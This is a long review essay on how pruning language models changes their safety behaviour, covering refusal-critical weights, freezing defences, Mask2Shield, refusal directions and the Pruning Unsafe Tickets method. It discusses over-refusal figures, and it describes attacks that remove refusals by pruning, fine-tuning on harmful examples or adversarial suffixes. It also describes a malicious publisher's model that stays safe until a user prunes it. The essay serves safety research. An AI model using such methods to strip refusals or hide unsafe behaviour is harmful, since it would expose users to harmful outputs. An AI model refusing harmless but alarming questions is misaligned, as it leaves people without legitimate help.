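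One reason to take the small gain seriously is that the refusal-phrase test Wei and colleagues used counts rambling as a jailbreak. The fall in attack success therefore could not have come from damage that made the model ramble.

The experiment has other weaknesses. GCG found its suffixes on unpruned models, and the researchers note that the suffixes may not transfer to a pruned one. They did not measure over-refusal, which matters because the procedure keeps the weights most important for refusal and deletes much of the rest. They also computed the scores on only the opening words of each refusal, after finding that full refusals produced a smaller effect.

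The accuracy limit was also loose. Three of the six tasks have two possible answers and the other three have about four, so guessing would score around 37.5% on average. The unpruned 7B model scored 58%, so a pruned model could lose about two-fifths of this advantage over guessing and still be included in the results.

### Why the ranking matters

If the calibration text for general pruning contains few refusals, a weight that matters mainly for refusing can get a low score and be removed early. Ranking weights by their importance for refusals protects them. This may be why Llama 2 Chat still refused plain harmful requests after losing more than half the weights in its linear layers, although general pruning was tested with jailbreak templates, which are a harder test than plain requests.

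Wei and colleagues also suggest that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety. Their scores can't establish this because the paper used the absolute value of the SNIP score, so a weight that strongly opposed refusals would also score high and survive the pruning. Some of the lowest-scoring weights may still help the model comply under attack, but finding out would require scoring them on harmful answers, as later work on harm-supporting weights does.

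Scoring and deleting the weights took about 12 minutes on one A100 graphics processor for the 7B model and half an hour for the 13B model.

### Freezing the refusal-critical weights

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, an obvious defence is to stop anyone from changing them. Wei and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning the 7B model on ordinary Alpaca instructions, which can weaken refusal even though the examples are harmless. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and let the others change. Attack success on plain harmful requests was as follows:

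| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the critical weights helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. With 100 examples, the model lost almost all its refusals even when two-thirds of its weights were frozen. Refusal may need the critical weights, but keeping them intact is not enough, because changes to other weights can override them. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates routes around the original safety mechanism.

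In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) looked for these routes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples and scored every weight by multiplying its change during training by its gradient. Then they froze the weights selected by this score, trained again, and looked for a new set. They present the lack of overlap between the two sets as part of their evidence, but the method guaranteed it, because a frozen weight doesn't change and therefore scores zero.

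The other test is more convincing. Copying only the first set of changes into the original Qwen-2 raised its rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 31.7%. Copying only the second set raised it to 30.5%, so changes to different weights did nearly the same damage.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze whole layers in six models from four families. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful examples, then copied the original model's internal state into it, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which copying restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B they froze 18 of 32 layers, yet after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% originally. The depth at which refusals could be restored had moved from layer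 15 to layer 27 or 28.

In these tests, freezing kept Llama's refusals near their original level with five harmful examples and still held at ten, but it had failed by 25. A judge that read the content also found fewer unsafe answers from all six models when the layers were frozen, even though explicit refusals had nearly vanished. Freezing might therefore help a company whose training data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but it won't stop an attacker who can choose how many to include. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a similar failure for defences that limit how far the weights may move in total, because fine-tuning still reached other harmful settings within the limit.

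### Mask2Shield: training refusal to survive pruning

Wei and colleagues proposed another response to the sparsity they had found, which was to make the refusal-critical regions harder to isolate. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, do this by training a model to refuse while some of its safety neurons are switched off. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP, together with the weights that produce it and pass it on. (Wei and colleagues use the same word for a single weight.)

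The method first finds neurons whose activity helps to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each training step then uses a pair of prompts. On the harmful prompt, the selected neurons are set to zero for the first 50 tokens of the answer, and the model has to learn to refuse without them. On the harmless prompt, all neurons stay on, and the model learns to match the answer of a frozen copy of its original self. The total loss adds the two parts:

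$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

Pruning is used here only during training. All the weights can change at that stage, and the neurons are switched back on afterwards, so nothing is missing from the finished model.

Ying and colleagues tested ten models against someone who holds the weights and prunes them to remove refusals. They selected the neurons to prune afresh on each defended model, which makes this an adaptive attack. These are some of the results, as successful attacks out of 313 harmful requests:

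| Model | Undefended | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 |

SafeNeuron, an earlier defence, freezes the safety neurons and trains the rest of the model; its figures come from its own paper. Mask2Shield reduced the number of successful attacks on each of the ten models, from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44. It also worked against TwinBreak, an attack that uses a different rule to select neurons and removes them in five rounds. On AdvBench, TwinBreak succeeded about 96% of the time against four undefended models and at most 6% of the time against versions trained with Mask2Shield.

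Switching off the right neurons was essential. The attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B still succeeded 220 times without this step, and 209 times when the same number of neurons were switched off at random. Including the harmless half of each pair also mattered. Without it, the attack never succeeded, but 73 of the model's answers to 100 school maths problems contained refusal phrases. With the full method, none did, though maths problems are a very easy test of over-refusal because nothing about them looks dangerous.

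Training used 600 pairs of prompts and usually took less than an hour on one graphics processor. That is little compute for fine-tuning, but the training updates every weight and needs a second copy of the model in memory. The effect on ability varied between models. Accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 74% to 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 33% to 26% for Gemma-7B and from 90% to 88% for Phi-4.

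Ying and colleagues did not test their defence against jailbreak prompts or an attacker who retrains the defended model. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) tests a similar method against jailbreak prompts that reword harmful requests in ten ways, including slang, role-play and appeals to experts. The method switches off safety neurons in stages during training, starting with the most important, and restores them all at the end. Average attack success fell from 48% to 18% for Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 27% for Qwen-3-4B, with smaller falls for two other models. Refusals of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill" changed by at most four percentage points, although the training data had included other prompts from the same test.

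It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from switching neurons off, because the method also trains the model on 1,000 extra examples of preferred and rejected answers. Many of these are about safety, and training on them could be enough to make the model refuse more jailbreak prompts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained one model without switching anything off, but they report only its resistance to pruning, which was much weaker. Circuit Breaker, an existing training method that prunes nothing, did slightly better on Llama-3-8B against the same ten kinds of prompt, with an average attack success rate of 16%.

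## General pruning on newer models

Hasan and colleagues got more refusals from Llama 2 Chat by removing a fifth of its attention weights. Nobody appears to have directly replicated that experiment on newer models, but several groups have pruned newer models for compression and measured how their safety changed. They found that light pruning made little difference, while heavy pruning usually made a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

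### Direct requests at 20% and 50% sparsity

Egashira and colleagues pruned five chat models of seven to nine billion parameters as a baseline for another experiment. They gave each model 300 harmful requests and asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. The requests had no jailbreak template around them, so the results can be compared with those from 2024 only indirectly. The sparsity levels refer to all the linear layers, not just attention. Attack success was as follows, in per cent:

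| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude 20% | Wanda 20% | SparseGPT 20% | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 50% | Wanda 2:4 | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 29.3 | 18.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 21.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
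| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 70.0 | 62.3 |

Pruning at 20% sparsity had very little effect on how often models answered harmful requests. Of the 15 pruned models, six answered more harmful requests than the original, six answered fewer and three answered the same number. The largest difference was 1.7 percentage points, or five requests out of 300. Unmodified models can vary by more than that. *SafeStart* (2026) reran unmodified models on 472 harmful requests in a different order, and the share of harmful answers moved by up to 2.75 points because graphics processors don't reproduce batched calculations exactly.

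There is also the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample. Two success rates near $p$, each from 300 requests, must differ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{300}}$$

to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That is 4.3 points for Qwen, which starts at 7.7%, and 7.9 points for Mistral, which starts at 43.7%. (Matching the answers request by request could detect smaller differences, but the totals alone don't allow it.) By this standard, 50% sparsity made Qwen, Llama and Mistral less safe with both Wanda and SparseGPT, while the changes in OLMo and Gemma are too small to interpret. The 2:4 pattern made all five models less safe.

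Attack success on direct requests was already very low for Gemma and OLMo, so pruning could barely reduce it. Mistral had much more room to improve, but pruning it to 20% sparsity changed its attack success by at most one percentage point. Hasan and colleagues also saw almost no change in Mistral.

Larger models seem to be less vulnerable to jailbreaks after pruning. Wanda at 50% sparsity raised attack success by 14 points in the 7B version of Qwen2.5, but by less than one point in the 14B version and less than three in the 32B version.

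### SparseGPT and the 2:4 pattern

SparseGPT differs from Wanda mainly in what it does after deleting a weight. Its importance score is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}$$

where $X$ holds the inputs from the calibration data and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $\lambda$ is zero, this is the square of the Wanda score and ranks the weights in a row identically. SparseGPT then works through the matrix in blocks, typically of 128 columns, and adjusts the surviving weights to keep the outputs close to their original values. Suppose two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Wanda would delete the 0.3 and leave the 0.5 as it was, whereas SparseGPT could raise the 0.5 to 0.8 and lose nothing.

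2:4 pruning removes as many weights as ordinary 50% pruning but allows less choice about which ones. If eight neighbouring weights have scores of 9, 8, 7, 1, 4, 3, 2 and 1, ordinary 50% pruning keeps the 9, 8, 7 and 4. 2:4 pruning keeps two from each group of four, so it deletes the 7 and keeps the 3.

In all five models, and with both methods, 2:4 pruning gave higher attack success than ordinary 50% pruning. It also reduced usefulness more. Qwen's average over five benchmarks fell from 71.2 to 57.0 with 50% Wanda and to 37.6 with 2:4 Wanda. But people who prune to save computing time have a strong reason to use 2:4 pruning. On Llama 3.1 8B, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured about 41,500 tokens per second before pruning, 42,300 after ordinary 50% pruning and 71,200 after 2:4 pruning.

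### When a broken model looks safer

One kind of heavy pruning did reduce attack success. When Egashira and colleagues removed half the weights by magnitude alone, the attack success rate fell from 43.7% to 33.3% for Mistral, and by two or three points for Qwen and Llama. But the pruning also made the models much less capable. Mistral's score on school maths problems dropped from 50.6% to 13.9%, and Qwen and Llama could no longer solve any. Because the models were so badly damaged, the drop in harmful answers doesn't show that they had become better at refusing.

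Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, separated refusals from breakdown directly. They pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images and has a version of Vicuna as its language model. They gave it 420 harmful inputs and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort the replies into genuine refusals, incoherent output and harmful compliance:

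| Wanda sparsity | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

At 50% sparsity the model complied less often than before pruning, but its genuine refusals had also nearly halved. A test that counted only harmful answers would have shown an improvement. The rows for 10% to 30% can be compared with the results of Hasan and colleagues, who used the same method at the same levels, though only on attention layers and without images. In this experiment, genuine refusals fell at every step. Up to 20% the changes are small, and the model complied with about five more inputs.

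Composite safety scores can hide changes in their components. Von Rad and colleagues score a compressed model relative to its original, which is set at 100, by averaging results for jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and over-refusal. After 50% pruning, Llama 3.1 8B scored almost 101 with either Wanda or SparseGPT, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 77 and 78. The Llama result may be compatible with the table from Egashira and colleagues, where 50% pruning with Wanda raised attack success from 7.3% to 16.3%. That rise reduces the share of safe answers from 92.7% to 83.7%, which is 90% of the original. Averaged with two unchanged components, this would give a score of about 97, and a small drop in over-refusal could account for the remaining difference.

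Removing whole layers also weakened refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested this on small models from several families. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before the removal and 29–51% after it, with a drop in every family.

### What pruning does to the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked inside compressed versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B. They used a technique from earlier work that finds a single "refusal direction" in the model's internal state. At a chosen layer and token position, they averaged this state over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

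$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which showed that it controlled refusal. Both interventions also worked after compression, so pruned models still refused by means of a single direction.

The direction itself had often moved. Chhabra and Khalili measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely instead of deleting it, left the direction almost unchanged, with similarities of at least 0.99. Pruning at 50% sparsity changed it much more:

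| Model and treatment | Similarity to original direction | Success of suffix attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unpruned | 1 | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda calibrated on ordinary answers | 0.54 | 24% |
| Llama 2, magnitude | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama 3, unpruned | 1 | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda calibrated on ordinary answers | 0.90 | 13% |

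Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift explains why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones, but their own figures make this doubtful. In both models, the Wanda version whose direction moved further resisted suffixes better. They also give no attack results for the quantised models, relying on earlier studies for the claim that these stay safe. Von Rad and colleagues found that safety depends on the quantisation method. AWQ, one of the two methods Chhabra and Khalili used, kept safety scores at 98 for Llama 3.1 and 93 for Qwen2.5, but GPTQ, another common method, lowered them to 84 and 87.

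### Restoring refusal after pruning

Whatever the cause of the damage, Chhabra and Khalili could partly reverse it. Their method, AIRD, takes the refusal direction from the original model and edits the attention and MLP output matrices in one layer of the pruned model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^\top W$$

Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{r}^\top$ shows that the part of each output along the refusal direction grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2$. The rest stays the same. The edit requires no training, but the edited matrices lose their zeros.

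The paper reports the benefit as a relative reduction in attack success. The largest reduction, 41%, was for suffix attacks on the Llama 2 version calibrated on ordinary answers. It would lower their success rate from 24% to about 14%, which is still above the 9% rate before pruning. Other reductions are small in absolute terms. In one Llama 3 test, attack success fell by a third, but from only 4 successes in 100. Accuracy on five language tasks hardly changed, but over-refusal was not measured, and it is an obvious risk when an edit amplifies refusal.

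Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restored some of the deleted weights instead. They used Wanda to remove half the weights from the language part of six vision-language models, and judged the models' answers to two sets of nearly 500 harmful prompts each with a safety classifier. To choose which weights to restore, they disabled each attention head in turn and measured how much this changed the model's internal response to harmful prompts. In the few heads with the largest effect, they restored deleted weights (which they call neurons) that scored high in importance for refusals and reasonably high for ordinary answers. They restored at most about two in every ten thousand deleted weights.

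| Model | Attack success, unpruned | Pruned | After restoration | Share of lost safety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

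All six models became less safe after pruning. Restoration helped all six, though it usually recovered only a small part of the loss. The Mistral-based model recovered fully, but it had lost only three points, and the reported figure is the best the researchers found after trying different settings of the method on the same test prompts. Other settings left attack success as high as 16.6%.

Li and colleagues also tried restoring the selected heads in full, which put back 18 times as many weights as the selective method in one model and 650 times as many in another. Attack success was slightly higher, which they take as a sign that some weights are harmful to safety. The differences were one and two prompts out of 500, so this experiment doesn't support the claim. Other researchers have since looked for such weights directly.

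It may be better to prevent the damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that chooses which channels (inputs to a weight matrix) to skip for each batch of prompts. The method runs a small sample of the prompts' internal states a few layers ahead to see which channels will matter. Patel and colleagues compare this preview with stored activity from harmful and harmless prompts. If it is closer to the harmful set, they reserve some places among the kept channels for those most active on harmful prompts, on the theory that these include the ones that produce refusals. The paper's formula for this test has the inequality reversed, but the written description is clear.

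Patel and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak collection after they removed 30% of the channels in the layers they pruned. The model refused 38% with the original dynamic method and 32% with random pruning. The "50%" improvement in the paper's summary is relative to the original dynamic method, and equals 19 percentage points. Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. The rate at which Llama 2 wrongly accepted prompts falls from 35% to 22% in the text but from 31% to 25% in the table. The experiment couldn't show whether pruning ever makes a model safer than the original, because the accuracy scores treat the unpruned model's behaviour as perfect.

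Retraining after pruning is a more thorough repair, but it can bring back the original model's faults. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model with safety examples reproduced the over-refusal of harmless prompts. Another training plan that used no safety examples produced a model that refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones.

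### What the calibration text protects

Pruning methods normally calibrate on general text. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) gives C4 web text as the default, and Egashira and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for their main experiments. Li and colleagues calibrated on harmless images and instructions. This data contains few or no refusals, so it does little to protect the weights that are critical for refusals.

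The results from Chhabra and Khalili fit this explanation. Suffix attacks worked on 24% of requests to Llama 2 when they calibrated Wanda on ordinary answers and on 13% when they used refusals. The corresponding rates for Llama 3 were 13% and 4%. These figures come from only 100 requests, but the rate was lower with refusals for both models. Calibrating on refusals also lowered Llama 2's score on a set of school science questions by about five points, and it didn't make either model clearly safer than the original.

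The calibration text also affects how well a pruned model keeps other abilities. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), it strongly affected accuracy at judging sentiment and answering questions, but hardly affected accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Von Rad and colleagues raised a pruned Llama 3.1's score on school maths problems from 37% to 55% by calibrating on reasoning problems instead of web text.

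Calibration data can affect a model more with SparseGPT than with Wanda, because SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights. Egashira and colleagues showed that a malicious publisher can prepare a model that seems safe until a user prunes it. When they calibrated SparseGPT on refusals, attack success on three such models fell from between 36% and 89% to below 4%, while benchmark scores dropped by about four points. With Wanda, attack success stayed above 85%. They did not try this on untampered models, so it isn't known whether it could make an ordinary model safer than it was before pruning.

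### Why the results differ from 2024

The most obvious difference between the studies is how much they pruned. Hasan and colleagues got their best result by removing about 6% of Llama 2 Chat's weights, and the gain reversed at 30% attention sparsity. Most later studies removed about half the weights in the layers they pruned. Damage to safety can also grow suddenly. In Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues measured attack success of 6.8% before pruning, 10.7% at 40% sparsity and 22.2% at 50%. The losses at high sparsity therefore don't contradict a gain at low sparsity.

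Egashira and colleagues found no gain from 20% pruning, which is closer to what was tested in 2024. But they pruned every linear layer, which removes about three times as much of a model as the attention-only pruning that worked best in 2024. Later researchers have not tested attention-only pruning on newer models.

The models also differ in their safety training and, as the different sizes of Qwen show, in how much damage a given level of sparsity does. Llama 2 Chat was unusually ready to refuse, and it may have been close to refusing many of the jailbreak prompts that worked on it. If so, a small change to its weights could have been enough to make it refuse some of them.

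The effect of pruning may depend mostly on the type of prompt. If light pruning mainly makes a model less likely to follow elaborate instructions, it would increase refusals of jailbreak templates but leave refusals of direct requests unchanged. That would reconcile the 2024 gain with the later results.

At higher sparsity, models also seem to get worse at recognising harm. A survey, *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), argues that pruning brings harmful and harmless prompts closer together in a model's internal state, so the model refuses less reliably. This is nearly the opposite of the theory that pruning helps refusals generalise. The 2:4 results from Egashira and colleagues fit the survey's argument, because all five models answered more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. With SparseGPT, for example, OLMo's refusals of harmless questions rose from 2.5% to 8.7%, and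 its attack success rose from 3% to 17%.

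## Pruning weights that are active during unsafe answers

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Si and colleagues identified and deleted the parts of a model that are most active when it gives unsafe answers, rather than pruning for compression. Their main test used Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2, whose refusals had hardly changed under general pruning. The new method reduced the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 22.8% to 1.17%, but the model also refused twice as many harmless requests.

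### Lottery tickets and unsafe tickets

The name comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which proposed that a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could learn the same task equally well by itself. To find it, Frankle and Carbin trained an image classifier, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their random starting values and trained again. Subnetworks with 10–20% of the original weights, or even fewer, matched the full network's accuracy with no more training than it needed. The same subnetworks did far worse when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin called the successful ones "winning tickets" because they had lucky random starting values.

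Si and colleagues use the term "unsafe ticket" for a sparse subnetwork that a model acquires in its first stage of training, keeps through safety training, and uses when it gives harmful answers. Removing this subnetwork should leave a "safety ticket", a network that still works but behaves more safely.

The analogy is loose because a winning ticket is defined by what it can learn alone from its starting values, and Si and colleagues never reset or retrain any weights or run an unsafe ticket by itself. Their experiments can show that deleting certain weights makes unsafe answers rarer, but that would also happen if those weights were just one of many things that unsafe answers depend on. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists scaling up as an open problem for the original idea. The pruning method doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true of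 language models.

### Collecting the model's own answers

A model may already refuse many of the requests on a public list of harmful prompts, so the list is a poor guide to what that model does wrong. Si and colleagues therefore first collected each model's own answers to harmful prompts. They took the prompts from the training data for circuit breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They cut each answer off at 50 tokens and labelled it safe or unsafe using Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, with a list of refusal phrases as a check. They then grouped each set, safe and unsafe, into 32 clusters of similar answers and picked 32 representative examples.

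It isn't clear what the safe set contained. The only prompts the paper names for this step are harmful ones, so most of the safe answers were probably refusals. If so, the method compares complying with a suspicious request to refusing one, and ordinary helpful answers don't affect the scores. Wei et al. and Orgad et al. guarded against this by exempting the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks from pruning.

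In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) answer "no" to a question about reporting the number of examples and the data splits, explaining that they did no training. But the unsafe answers determine which weights the method prunes, so their make-up matters as much as that of a training set.

### A score that depends on the inputs

The importance score is a version of the Wanda score from Sun and colleagues that counts activity only on the answer's tokens:

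$$S'_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{\text{answer}} \rVert_2$$

(The formula in the paper takes the norm over each token's whole input, which would give every weight in a matrix the same multiplier. The version here follows standard Wanda, which is presumably what the researchers ran.) They computed this once on the unsafe answers and once on the safe ones, then divided:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{S'^{\,\text{unsafe}}_{ij}}{S'^{\,\text{safe}}_{ij} + \epsilon}$$

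The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A score of 1.5 means the weight carries 50% more signal during unsafe answers than during safe ones.

The paper does not mention that the size of the weight appears in both halves of this fraction and almost cancels:

$$I_{ij} \approx \frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2}{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert_2} = \frac{\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2}{\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert_2}$$

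Suppose an input has a norm of 12 during unsafe answers and 8 during safe ones. A weight of 0.5 on that input scores 6/4, and a weight of 0.01 scores 0.12/0.08, which are both 1.5. Since all the weights on an input get nearly the same score, deleting the top-scoring 10% of a matrix's weights comes close to disconnecting a tenth of its inputs, rather than selecting individual weights.

Like the original Wanda score, this one doesn't measure whether a signal helps cause an answer. If many of the unsafe answers are about chemistry, signals related to chemistry will rank highly whether or not they contribute to complying. SNIP would do better at this, but computing its gradients takes more memory.

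### Greedy and beam search

Si and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a component and prune one component at a time. To choose one, they put each component's scores on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then add up the top 10% of the results. A component gets a high total if some of its inputs stand out sharply from the rest. Each step deletes the top 10% of weights in the chosen component, and pruning stops once at least 3% of the model's weights have been removed.

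Greedy search, the simpler method, always picks the component with the highest total. It doesn't account for how two deletions could do more damage together than separately.

Beam search explores several sequences of deletions in parallel. It begins by pruning each of the five highest-scoring components in a separate copy of the model. It then rescores every copy and tries up to five further deletions in each, which gives at most 25 new versions. The search keeps the best five for the next round. A good version should assign high probability to safe answers and low probability to unsafe ones, so its loss should be low on held-out safe answers and high on unsafe ones.

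The paper defines the quantity for comparing versions as

$$L = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

and keeps the versions with the highest $L$, which is backwards. A version with a loss of 1 on safe answers and 3 on unsafe ones would score −2, and rank below a worse version with losses of 2 and 1, which would score +1. The pruned models did become safer, so the sign is probably wrong only in the text.

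After the search, the researchers chose a final version based on how often it gave unsafe answers and how useful it was on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that they did not use for testing.

### Fewer unsafe answers and more refusals

The main safety test used requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks, and sampled three answers to each. Si and colleagues compared pruning with three other defences. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a public safety dataset. Another was circuit breakers, which fine-tune a model so that its internal state moves away from its usual course when it starts a harmful answer, and the answer breaks down. The last was goal prioritisation, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. It leaves the weights alone and adds a long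 prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
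| Beam pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Beam pruning cut unsafe answers from 137 to 7, and all seven involved misinformation. On a second set of harmful questions, CatHarmfulQA, the number fell from 188 to 9. Pruning the same share of weights evenly in a single pass badly damaged the model and left it much less safe, so the choice of components matters. The paper doesn't test removing random weights from the components the search chose, which would have shown how much scoring the weights within each component helps.

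The unsafe rates are probably too low, both before and after pruning. An answer counted as unsafe only if Llama Guard flagged it and it contained no phrase from the refusal list. That list includes "illegal", "unethical" and "As an", so detailed instructions with a warning that the activity is illegal would count as safe. Llama Guard also missed about three in ten unsafe answers in Meta's own tests. Zou and colleagues, who used HarmBench's classifier, found that the same Mistral model complied with 57.8% of harmful requests.

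A drop from 137 to 7 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but part of it could come from the pruned model adding warnings more often. Llama Guard had also labelled the answers used for pruning, so any kind of harm it fails to recognise would be missing from both the pruning data and the test results.

The settings may also have been tuned on the HarmBench test itself. In the appendix, Si and colleagues vary the share of weights deleted at each step, the length of the answers and the number of clusters. The chosen values (10%, 50 tokens and 32 clusters) gave the lowest unsafe rate in each comparison. The rates are all consistent with a total of 600 answers, the same number as in the HarmBench test, and the 10% setting has exactly the greedy method's score in the main results. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Even the worst setting, which deleted 1% at each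 step, brought unsafe answers down to 7.5%.

### Is the loss of usefulness minimal?

The pruned model's score on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of answers to open-ended questions, fell by 0.94 points, or nearly 12%. This loss is noticeable, though the paper's abstract describes the gains as coming "with minimal utility loss". The pruned model was clearly still usable.

Over-refusal is the bigger drawback. Si and colleagues measured it with harmless prompts that are meant to look harmful, taken from *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024). The unpruned model refused 22.7% of them and the pruned model 46.0%. The pruned model would therefore refuse legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or computer security roughly twice as often.

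Ordinary benchmarks can miss a rise in refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), models with either of two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but the defences raised refusals of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions by 8 and 16 percentage points. Pruning raised these refusals by 23 points in Mistral-7B, though on a different set of prompts.

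The quality scores in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* are especially poor at revealing unnecessary refusals. The researchers used a language model, Gemma 3 27B, to grade answers to both the harmless prompts and the MT-Bench questions. The average grade on the harmless prompts rose slightly after pruning, from 7.71 to 7.73, although the tested model now refused nearly half of them. Gemma apparently scores polite refusals about as highly as helpful answers.

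The over-refusal may have arisen because the safe set consisted mostly of refusals. In that case, nothing in the search would have protected the signals that the model needs for answering harmless but alarming questions. Refusals of harmful HarmBench requests rose by 37.5 percentage points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, while unsafe answers fell by less than 22 points, so pruning must also have turned many answers that the judge considered safe into refusals. An easy test of this explanation would be to include helpful answers to harmless but alarming questions in the safe set.

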